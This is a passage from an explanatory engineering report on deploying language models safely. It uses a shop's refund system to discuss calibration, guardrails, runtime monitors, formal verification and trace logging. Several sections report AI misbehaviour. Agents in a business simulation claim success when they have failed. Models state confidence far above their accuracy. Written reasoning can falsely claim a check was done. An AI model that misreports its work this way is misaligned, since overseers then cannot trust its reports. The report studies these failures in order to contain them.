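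The shop's system would abstain by passing the request to a clerk. With the score that separates 9,000 decisions from 1,000, the shop could handle the 9,000 automatically with an error rate of 1%. With the constant score of 96%, any threshold would accept either every decision, with an error rate of 4%, or none. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 300 accepted cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%.

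Engineers can also let the model decide when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low. When the researchers altered one model's internal activity to raise its confidence, it abstained less. So the models use something like confidence to decide, but nothing sets their threshold for abstaining at the level an engineer needs. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions.

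### When live requests differ from the labelled ones

All of this assumes that live requests resemble the labelled ones. Formally, conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases together is equally likely. The shop would violate this condition if it labelled requests in June and relied on them during the Christmas returns, or if it switched to a new model.

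It is hard to predict how much a change in the data will damage a confidence score. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the first months of COVID-19. Coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer, fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests for changed data detected a change on all eight, but their readings were almost unrelated to the size of the fall. Engineers using these tests would therefore have known to recheck their scores, but not which ones had failed.

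Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models could see other models' answers. Calibration without those answers guaranteed 90% coverage, but coverage fell to 74% when the other models all gave the same wrong answer. Engineers who calibrated a component alone and later showed it a second model's answers would risk the same failure.

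One repair is to give more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that this would restore coverage if the weights were accurate, but that accurate weights are hard to get. Reweighting also can't help when the right answers have changed. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, some of the old labels become wrong and have to be replaced.

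### How well current models predict their own success

Three studies from 2026 compared models' expected success with their actual success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, February) had coding agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model whether each patch was correct. Sánchez (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, September) gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, November) tested a model on open problems in geometry. The table's rows for Sánchez show results for two of the six models when given only the relevant documents.

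| Study | Model | Mean stated confidence | Actually right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% | Not given |
| Sánchez | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% | Not given |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

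The coding agents' scores were far too high and hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones. Agents that saw only the task and the existing code, before anyone had written a patch, ranked the tasks slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Agents that watched the work in progress often lowered their scores, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

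Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, at roughly twice the cost, but it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally. Platt scaling of the original estimates was cheaper and reduced the error to 0.01. It doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Like the refund component that always reports 96%, the scaled estimates are well calibrated but do little to separate good outputs from bad. For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more on bad patches than on good ones, which suggests that the agents found some real faults, but again the sample is too small to be sure.

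The newer models' confidence scores in Sánchez's test were much closer to their actual accuracy, though these models were also much better at the task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers about the relevant documents, so a threshold of 90 would have caught none of its mistakes. Claude Fable 5 was right on 95% of the answers it scored at 90 or above. That fell to 89% when Sánchez added irrelevant documents, though its stated confidence barely changed. Its low scores were still informative, since five of the six answers it scored below 60 were wrong.

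Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the grading. In the test with irrelevant documents, 72% of the wrong answers with a confidence score, across all six models, had a score of 80 or more. That share fell to about 50% after a partial review of the grades. The grading program had rejected some right answers over formatting, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Marking right answers wrong makes any model look overconfident, so engineers should check the answer key before they adjust the confidence score.

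### The conjecture study

The largest gap in the table needs the most care to interpret. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, then had it attempt the other 87. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, so anyone planning from its forecasts would have expected about 54 solutions. It settled nine, a success rate of 0.103, with proofs checked by the Lean proof assistant.

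The model selected problems on which its confidence was high, which inflates the gap between its forecasts and its success rate. If its estimates are partly noise, the list will include many problems where it overestimated its chances and leave out those where it underestimated them. The list also excluded any forecast below 50%, so a success rate near 10% guaranteed a gap of at least 40 points. The average gap might be much smaller on problems that someone else had chosen.

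But the selection doesn't explain everything. A calibrated forecaster would solve about half the problems it rates at 50%, whoever chose them, but this model solved only two of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully. The model settled 24% of the problems it rated at 75% or higher (4 of 17) and 7% of the rest (5 of 70). The AUROC was 0.714, but it is uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way because there were only nine successes and some of them used related proofs. The ranking may therefore be much better or worse than it looks.

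### Training an agent to forecast

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried to improve the forecasts by training. A small agent did text-based household tasks and, at each step, stated its chance *c* of eventually succeeding. Part of its reward was 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance is *p*, the average of this part is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when the agent states its true chance, *c* = *p*.

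Across four versions of the training, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of that drop came from lower confidence overall. Mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Always forecasting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better), and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

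The better evidence comes from the first three steps of each task, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. A similar gain would help the shop decide which requests to send to a clerk, but wouldn't help it choose between two conflicting answers to the same request.

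### Ranking outputs and reading probabilities

A score can be useful for ranking decisions even if it isn't calibrated, as long as wrong decisions tend to score lower than correct ones on the shop's own requests. The shop can test this by labelling a random sample of decisions and comparing the error rate in the lowest-scoring tenth with the overall rate of 4%. If the lowest tenth has an error rate of 31%, as in the example, and the clerk has time for 1,000 checks a day, most of those checks should go to the lowest-scoring decisions. Some should still go to randomly chosen high-scoring decisions, because a repeated mistake, such as the miscounted return period, can get a high score every day.

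The shop needs more evidence to read the score as a probability. It has to compare the score with outcomes on recent requests, using the same model version, the same prompt and the same way of asking for the score. It also needs enough labels in each band it plans to use. To confirm to within about a percentage point that a 99% band is 99% right, it needs roughly 400 labels from that band, which cost $600. Without that comparison, the shop shouldn't decide whether a check is worth paying for by treating a stated 97% as a 3% chance of losing $50, an expected loss of $1.50.

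## How can the surrounding software limit the harm of a wrong answer?

The shop can use confidence scores to send doubtful refunds to a clerk, but a component that counts the return period from the wrong date may report high confidence every time. The shop can still control what happens after the model answers. Usually, the model only proposes an action, and ordinary code determines whether it takes effect. The refund component writes "approve, $50", but a conventional program makes the payment, and only after checking the proposal against the order record. Engineers call such a check a guardrail. It runs outside the model and can block, change or redirect an output.

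*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes this arrangement for software development. Inside a bounded region, the model may take any route and call its tools in any order, but its output is only working material. An exit check then determines whether the result becomes authoritative, so that later steps may build on it. Engineers set the acceptance conditions before the run starts. The check covers only the properties that later steps use. For the shop, these are the order number, the decision and the amount, but not the wording of the message. Two runs can still produce different refunds that both pass, such as $50 and $45 for a slightly damaged coat.

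When a check runs matters as much as what it checks. Mandl and colleagues see no need for a check after every model call, but a check at the end comes too late if a tool has already changed something outside the system. They cite measurements by Dhage in which restricting an agent's steps and validating its output had mixed effects on repeatability. Most set-ups became fully repeatable only when the software also checked the agent's plan against a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted format, before any tool ran.

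### One request on its way to payment

Suppose a customer writes that a $50 jacket arrived torn, and the component approves a refund of $500.

The software first requires the model's answer to follow a fixed format: an order number, one of three decisions and an amount. It can enforce the format while the model is writing by setting the probability of every token that would break it to zero. The $500 still passes because it is a valid number. A fixed format also forces the model to choose a listed decision even when none fits, such as when the customer wants an exchange, so the list must include "escalate".

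The software next checks the refund against the order record. The order must belong to this customer, and the new refund plus any earlier ones must not exceed the price paid. The $500 refund fails this check. Engineers can reuse the rules from their pre-release property tests on live requests. Suppose the checks stop 100 of the 400 daily mistakes and no correct decisions. That saves $5,000 a day, less $150 for a clerk to decide the 100 cases. The other 300 mistakes, which cost $15,000 a day, pass the checks because they are consistent with the order record, but they break the refund policy.

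A spending cap limits how much money a mistake can lose. The shop might send any refund above $200 to a clerk and also cap the daily total. If it normally pays out $300,000 a day and sets the cap at $400,000, a fault that approves everything can add at most $100,000 to a day's payments. The shop can also send every repeat request to a clerk. If the clerk refuses them all, a customer who sends an undeserved request eight times has a 4% chance of approval instead of 28%.

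None of these safeguards work if the component can pay a refund without going through them. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (an account used by a program). They also recommend turning the written procedure into permissions and independent checks that the agent can't waive. The refund component should be able to read one customer's order and submit a refund proposal. It shouldn't hold the payment password, and it shouldn't be able to edit the delivery date, because a rule check is useless if the component can change the record the check uses.

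The software then makes the refund as reversible as it can. A database transaction completes all its changes or none of them, so the shop can't record a refund without also reducing the amount still refundable on that order. The bank is outside the database, so rolling back the transaction can't reverse a payment. For processes that span several systems, Mandl and colleagues point to compensation steps, which engineers define in advance to undo each action's effect. The shop could hold each payment for an hour, during which it can cancel the payment without losing money. After that, compensation means asking the customer for the money back. Some actions can't be compensated for, such as sending an email that the customer then reads, so the software has to check them beforehand.

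When the rules reject a proposal, retrying once and then sending the case to a clerk is safer than asking the model repeatedly, because repeated attempts select for answers that pass the rules, even if they are wrong. The shop also needs a plan for when the model is unavailable. For example, a simple rule could refund items under $20 within 30 days of delivery and queue everything else. Refusing every request the software can't process would be cheaper for the shop, but customers would bear the cost of the failure.

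Finally, a circuit breaker stops automatic refunds when errors rise. The rule checks normally reject 100 proposals in 10,000, or 1%. Suppose the software counts rejections in batches of 200 requests, about half an hour's traffic, and stops automatic refunds when a batch contains eight. A normal batch has two on average and reaches eight by chance about once in 1,000 batches, so the shop would see a false alarm roughly every 20 days. If an update garbled the delivery dates and the rejection rate rose to 10%, a batch would contain about 20 rejections and the breaker would almost certainly trip on the first full batch. Sending everything to clerks for two hours would then cost about $1,250. The breaker reacts only to mistakes that the rules detect, so a fault that produced more undetected mistakes would not trip it.

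### Handing control to something simpler

Safety engineers use a stricter version of the same idea, called runtime assurance. A complex controller, perhaps a trained model, normally runs the system. A monitor checks whether the system is about to leave a defined safe region, and if it is, a switch transfers control to a simple controller. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller thoroughly, but not the complex controller.

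*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is leaving that airspace, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI. Industry guidelines for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorse this approach.

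The monitor must hand over control while the simple controller still has room to stop the drone. If the drone flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second and the simple controller can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 20² / (2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the switch must be triggered at least 60 metres inside the boundary. A monitor that switched only at the boundary would always switch too late, even if its code had no faults. The safe region must therefore consist of the states from which the simple controller can still recover.

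This carries over to language models only if the monitor can measure the boundary without relying on a model. The shop can check prices and dates against its records, but not whether the jacket was torn on arrival. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that contain no machine learning from guards that depend on it to perceive the world, and only the first kind can get full conventional assurance. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber self-driving car detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before a fatal collision, but its software kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" and never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. A guard that used those classifications would have had the same problem. A second model that reads the customer's photograph may help the shop, but both models can misread the same picture.

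The software also needs a safe state to fall back to. A refund can wait an hour for a clerk with little harm. A chatbot's answer about bereavement fares isn't held for review in this way, and a false one can do harm as soon as the customer relies on it. The chatbot could fall back to quoting the airline's published policy word for word, provided the software can tell when to do so.

The guard also must not intervene too often. If it raised false alarms as often as the shop's AI judge, it would make 480 customers a day wait for no reason. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with simple emergency braking in self-driving cars. The main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brakes. Braking also doesn't deal with every hazard.

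Sometimes changing the task is easier than improving the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it no longer needs sophisticated perception. The shop could likewise release refunds only after the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. The guard could then check for a barcode scan instead of assessing the customer's story, although the scan still wouldn't show who tore the jacket.

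### Why assure the system and not the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" to mean a justified claim that harmful failures will stay below some stated rate. Their argument starts from the limits of testing. A modern airliner's critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, which is around 115,000 years. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failure.

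Aviation reaches such rates because engineers understand the design and have reasons to believe that it contains few faults, which lets them conclude more from each hour of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about another 10*n* such hours. Nobody understands a trained model's internal workings well enough to be that confident in it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to trust the model as little as possible and to build layers of simpler systems around it, ending in conventional ones that can be assured in the usual way. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers try to assure the model itself through careful training, tuning and examination. They accept that both approaches have merit and that real systems will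 often combine them.

The shop's case differs from the airliner's because testing can measure a 4% error rate, but the argument still applies to the shop's rarer and larger losses. No practical test could show that the component will never empty the refund account. A daily limit enforced in a few lines of code can come close to guaranteeing this, as long as the component can't bypass the limit.

The main objection to guards is that they protect only against hazards someone has thought of, and nobody can list all the hazards of a general-purpose model. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers go through a system's outputs and consider what would happen if each were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts such as "is a lie" and "is offensive" for AI. That helps, but a language model can also promise a customer a free coat, give medical advice about a wool allergy,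 or do something nobody has listed.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that tolerating faults depends on well-defined requirements, and they call for new methods of hazard analysis suited to AI. For general-purpose systems, they rely more on resilience, meaning recovery after a failure. Resilience suits only uses where some failures are acceptable.

How much the objection matters depends on what the component can do. The shop can't list every reason the model might approve $500, but the price check stops the payment whether the cause was a misplaced zero, a manipulative customer or a bad update. The model can output only one of three decisions and an amount, so the list of possible effects is short. The possible effects of free text can't be listed this way, so the shop might do better to build its messages from approved sentences. An agent that can write and run its own programs is even harder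 to limit, because it can do anything its account permits.

### Outputs that carry their own evidence

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying, however unreliable the source. Claims about software can be checked in a similar way if the model writes a formal proof, in a language where every step must follow fixed rules. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model's invented steps do no harm here, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Repeated attempts are risky with the shop's partial rules but safe with a proof checker, because a proof that passes establishes the stated theorem.

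Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, whereas such proofs had historically taken years of expert effort. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and Claude patched some of them.

The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and look for crashes. These tests can only sample the possible inputs, since inputs of just 20 bytes have about 10^48 possible values. A proof covers them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the places where fuzz tests enter the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a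 crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proofs.

That strong result applies only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. It doesn't cover other ways of calling the libraries. A program that never crashes can also still give wrong answers. For example, a decompression program could return an empty file for every input. Proving full correctness requires a specification of what the program should do. The seL4 operating-system kernel has such a specification, and a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code meet it for every input.

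Faults can also lie in software that the proof depends on without verifying. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes tests of a verified version of the compression library zlib, which ten AI agents had written and proved in the language Lean. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs did not cover. Proving properties of the final machine code reduces this risk, because the proof no longer depends on a bug-free compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more widely used.

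When a model also writes the specification, the specification is the weaker point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example in *The proof is in the spec*, though their employer sells formal verification and benefits from the need for expert help. A model had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translation made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The checker correctly accepted the proof, but the proof did not establish the original claim.

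A program can also pass a verifier without any check that its answer is right. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple coding tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result, so the verifier had checked things like whether the program finishes, but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from the specification, though this figure may undercount the useful proofs because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a definition. The original method had not asked for postconditions, and the fault lies in reporting such programs simply as "verified".

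Requiring that link to the specification is not enough either. A different method always enforced it, but 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of tasks and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak. For example, if a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass.

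A refund decision can come with evidence too, though not proof. The shop could require the component to name the policy clause it applied, the item's price, the delivery date and the number of days since delivery. Ordinary code could then look up the price and date and recalculate the days. If the component had counted from the order date, the code would catch the wrong number. But if the engineer who wrote the check had also counted from the order date, the code would confirm the mistake. The order record also can't show whether the customer tore the jacket.

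### Valid actions that are wrong

Most business software has built-in checks, but one study shows how little they can catch. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used program for managing orders, stock and staff. They gave coding agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the database credentials, a set of company policies and a task. In one task, a customer needed 40 office chairs within a week for at most $12,000, another customer needed 30 within ten days, and the company had to keep a gross margin of at least 25%. The agents wrote and ran their own programs to do the work, and a separate program then compared the final database with the correct result.

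The agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% in ten easy scenarios, but performance broke down as the researchers added decisions and constraints. Odoo rejected malformed actions, such as those with a wrong field name, but accepted properly formed actions that broke company policy or wasted money.

One policy allowed purchases only from American vendors. The database had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent picked vendors whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern". In another task, an agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. An agent scheduling a holiday split up days off that had to be consecutive. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had done the task properly.

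Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to lopsided feedback. The software returns an error message when an agent's code contains an error, so the agent can fix it, but returns none when the agent breaks a purchasing policy. A report of success is therefore good evidence that the code ran but poor evidence that the business got what it wanted. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably fail less often, but Odoo would still return no error message if they chose the wrong vendor.

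The company could turn some of its policies into checks. Code can read a vendor's country, test whether dates are consecutive and calculate a margin. If the first customer pays the full $12,000, or $300 a chair, each chair may cost the company no more than $225. It is harder to check that a plan is the cheapest available, because the checking program would have to work out the best plan itself. The researchers could compare the final database with a correct result they had prepared in advance, but a working business can't prepare one for every order.

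Ivanov and colleagues expect guardrails for particular fields to remain important in the near term, but note that these guardrails deal with failures one at a time. Nobody has found a rule for the shop's 300 remaining mistakes. The payment service will confirm a $50 refund whether the jacket arrived torn or the customer tore it.

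## What should be logged and watched in operation?

The shop's rule checks stop 100 of the component's 400 daily mistakes, and the other 300 go through without an error message. If a customer complains three weeks later, an engineer has to work out what happened from whatever the software saved at the time. The team also needs daily figures across all requests, because the error rate can double without any single case looking unusual.

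### What a trace must hold

A trace is a linked record of every step in handling one request. Suppose the component has refused the customer whose parcel took two weeks to arrive. An engineer needs eight things to find the cause.

| Saved in the trace | What the engineer can check |
|---|---|
| The customer's message | Whether the customer named the right order |
| The order record, as the component read it | Whether it included the delivery date |
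| The prompt and policy, with version numbers | Whether the policy said to count from delivery |
| The model's name, version and settings | Whether the supplier had just changed the model |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the delivery lookup failed |
| The model's full output | What it decided, and on what stated grounds |
| Guardrail decisions | Which checks ran, and with what result |
| The final effect | What the customer was told and paid |

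If the delivery date was missing from the order record, the fault is in the software that fetched the record. If the date and a clear policy were both there, the model misapplied the policy. Many of the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed could not tell these two failures apart.

The trace has to hold a copy of the order record as it was at the time, because a link to the live record will show only its current contents. The trace should take the final effect from the payment service, not the model, since agents often report success when they have failed. Even with a complete trace, an engineer may not be able to reproduce the failure, because the same input can give a different answer next time.

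Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is worth saving, but it is an incomplete record of what the model did. Pan and colleagues point out that it can misrepresent how a model reached its conclusion, even if the answer is right. For example, the refund component might write that it had checked the delivery date without looking it up. Tool calls and final effects are better evidence because the surrounding software records them whether or not the model mentions them.

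### A common format for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines standard formats for monitoring data, so tools from different companies can read the same records. In its format, a trace consists of spans, each covering one operation and containing a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. The trace for a refund request might have one span for the whole job and smaller ones inside it for the order lookup, the model call, the rule checks and the payment.

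The older fields suit web servers and databases, but don't cover details such as the number of tokens a model used. According to Greptime (2026), a database company's blog, OpenTelemetry set up a working group on generative AI in April 2024. The group first covered calls to language models and has since added agents, tool calls, the capture of prompts and replies, and quality scores.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that the name of a model-call span consists of the operation and the requested model. Other fields hold the number of tokens and the model that replied. The two models can differ, for instance when a general model name points to the newest version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* warns that the provider field can be wrong, because many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format. It suggests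 using both model names and the server's address to identify the system.

These conventions are unfinished. They now have their own repository, which lists their status as "Development". TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, noted that they had no official release as of August 21, 2026. OpenObserve, another vendor, considers the fields for ordinary model calls mature enough for live dashboards but says those for agents are still changing. A team can sensibly adopt the conventions now if it records which version it uses. Otherwise, when a field is renamed, the measurement could appear to drop suddenly to zero. The shop would still have to add its own fields, such as the policy version and the amount paid.

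### Full logs and privacy

A customer explaining a return may mention an illness, a divorce or a home address, and a full trace includes all of it. For this reason, an older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any tool that captured prompts and replies to let users turn the capture off. In the current version, capture is off by default. A team that keeps this default will have the model names, token counts and timings for every request, but not the customer's message or the model's answer, and may not notice they are missing until it needs them.

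The shop can reduce the conflict by storing the text separately from the rest of the trace, removing card numbers and addresses, and letting only a few people read it. It can also delete the text sooner than the other fields. But it has to keep the text for longer than it takes to discover a failure, which is often longer than people expect. With a 30-day limit, an engineer could not reconstruct a failure that the shop discovered after 10 weeks.

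### Signals that arrive at once, and signals that need labels

The software can measure some warning signs within seconds: how long the model takes, how often its output breaks the required format, how often it declines to answer, and how often the guardrails reject a proposal. The shop can track these figures for all 10,000 requests because measuring them doesn't require knowing the right decision. They reveal breakdowns well, such as a garbled data feed, but they don't reveal a mistaken $50 refund that the model proposes quickly, in the correct format, and that passes the guardrails.

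To learn whether refund decisions were right, a clerk has to label a random sample of them, including approvals nobody has questioned. At $1.50 each, 200 labels a day cost $300. Complaints are a poor substitute because a customer who wrongly gets nothing may write in, but one who wrongly gets $50 probably won't. Complaints might even fall if the component became too generous.

### Why drift need not mean more errors

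Between these two kinds of signal are measures of drift, which compare recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period. They need no labels. One common measure is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (*b*<sub>i</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>) ln(*b*<sub>i</sub>/*a*<sub>i</sub>).

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the share of cases that fell in category *i* during the reference period, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the recent share. The index is zero if the shares have not changed, and by a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 is a large shift. For free text, engineers can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

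Suppose 10% of the shop's requests concern damaged goods. The component gets 13% of those wrong and 3% of the rest, which gives the usual 4% overall. After a bad batch of coats, damage claims rise to 30% of requests. The PSI is 0.27, and the error rate rises to 0.3 × 13% + 0.7 × 3%, or 6%. When the batch has sold out and the share falls back to 10%, the PSI is again 0.27, because the formula gives the same value in both directions, but the error rate falls by a third, to 4%. If the component handled damage claims as well as other requests, neither shift would change the error rate.

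Errors can also rise without any visible drift. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the component's instructions, the requests and decisions may look the same, but every refusal for lateness between day 31 and day 60 will be wrong. Engineers call this concept drift. An update could also double the number of mistakes without changing the approval rate, by making the component wrongly approve 200 more requests a day and wrongly refuse 200 more.

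A drift alarm is a reason to label more cases, especially in the categories that have grown, because the alarm doesn't measure the error rate.

### How long a control chart takes

A control chart plots a daily figure against a limit that ordinary luck rarely exceeds. Factories have used such charts for about a century. With *n* labelled outputs a day and a normal error rate *p*, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

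*np* + 3√(*np*(1 − *p*)).

With 200 labels a day and a 4% error rate, the average is 8 errors a day and the limit is 16.3, so the alarm goes off at 17. If the true rate doubles to 8%, a day's sample has a 43% chance of containing at least 17 errors. The average wait for an alarm is one day divided by that chance, or 2.3 days. The table compares this with a sample of 50.

| | 200 labels a day | 50 labels a day |
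|---|---|---|
| Average errors at the normal 4% | 8 | 2 |
| Errors that trigger the alarm | 17 | 7 |
| Average time between false alarms | 330 days | 280 days |
| Average time to detect a doubling to 8% | 2.3 days | 9.8 days |
| Extra mistakes by then | About 900 | About 3,900 |
| Daily cost of labels | $300 | $75 |

While the error rate is doubled, each day of delay adds 400 mistakes, which cost $20,000. With the larger sample, the shop detects the problem about 7.5 days sooner and saves about $150,000 each time. The larger sample costs $225 a day more, so it pays for itself if the error rate doubles at least once every 22 months or so. These delays assume that the clerk labels each day's sample the same day. If labelling takes a week, both delays are a week longer.

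Small changes can do more damage than large ones because they take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 5%, the chart with 200 labels takes 42 days on average to raise an alarm. By then the shop has made about 4,200 extra mistakes, compared with 900 when the rate doubles. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small changes faster. Each day, the number of errors minus a reference value, such as nine, is added to a running total, which is reset to zero if it goes negative. With an alarm at a total of 16, the CUSUM chart would produce about as many false alarms as the ordinary chart but detect the rise to 5% in roughly two weeks.

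An AI judge could detect a rise in errors even faster, because it can read every decision. The shop's judge normally flags 760 outputs a day. If the component's error rate rose to 5%, the judge would flag about 825 a day, and the count would typically exceed its control limit within three or four days. At 8% it would flag about 1,020, enough to trigger an alarm on the first day. But this works only if the judge can spot the new mistakes, so the clerk's random sample is still necessary.

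These charts all treat mistakes as independent, but real mistakes come in clusters. Pan and colleagues note that field records of failures often vary more than simple models predict, and recommend adjusting for this. If the shop's daily count had twice the expected variance, the alarm threshold would have to rise from 17 errors to 20 to avoid frequent false alarms, and real changes would then take longer to detect.

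### Three faults at Anthropic

In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, the AI company Anthropic explained that its Claude models had been giving worse answers for several weeks because of three faults in the systems that run them.

| Fault | Began | First fix | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | September 4 | 30 days |
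| Some tokens got far too high a probability, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | August 25 | September 2 | 8 days |
| The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | August 25–26 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | 9 to 18 days |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the fault affected some users much more often than average.

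Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. The shop faces the same conflict between privacy and diagnosis over its logs.

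A fault of this size would barely show on the shop's chart. Suppose 0.8% of refund requests, or 80 a day, went to a faulty server that got half of them wrong. The overall error rate would rise from 4% to only 4.4%, and the chart with 200 labels would take over four months on average to raise an alarm. But if the traces record which server handled each request, the clerk could label ten requests from each group of servers and would find about five errors in the ten from the faulty group. Splitting the figures by server, model version and type of request is a good way to find concentrated faults. Each extra chart adds false alarms, so the shop should confirm an alarm with a few more labels before acting.

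Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it planned to run them continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which is easy to run and needs no labels. The company was already releasing changes to small groups of users first, but this did not prevent these faults.

### A false tip to the police

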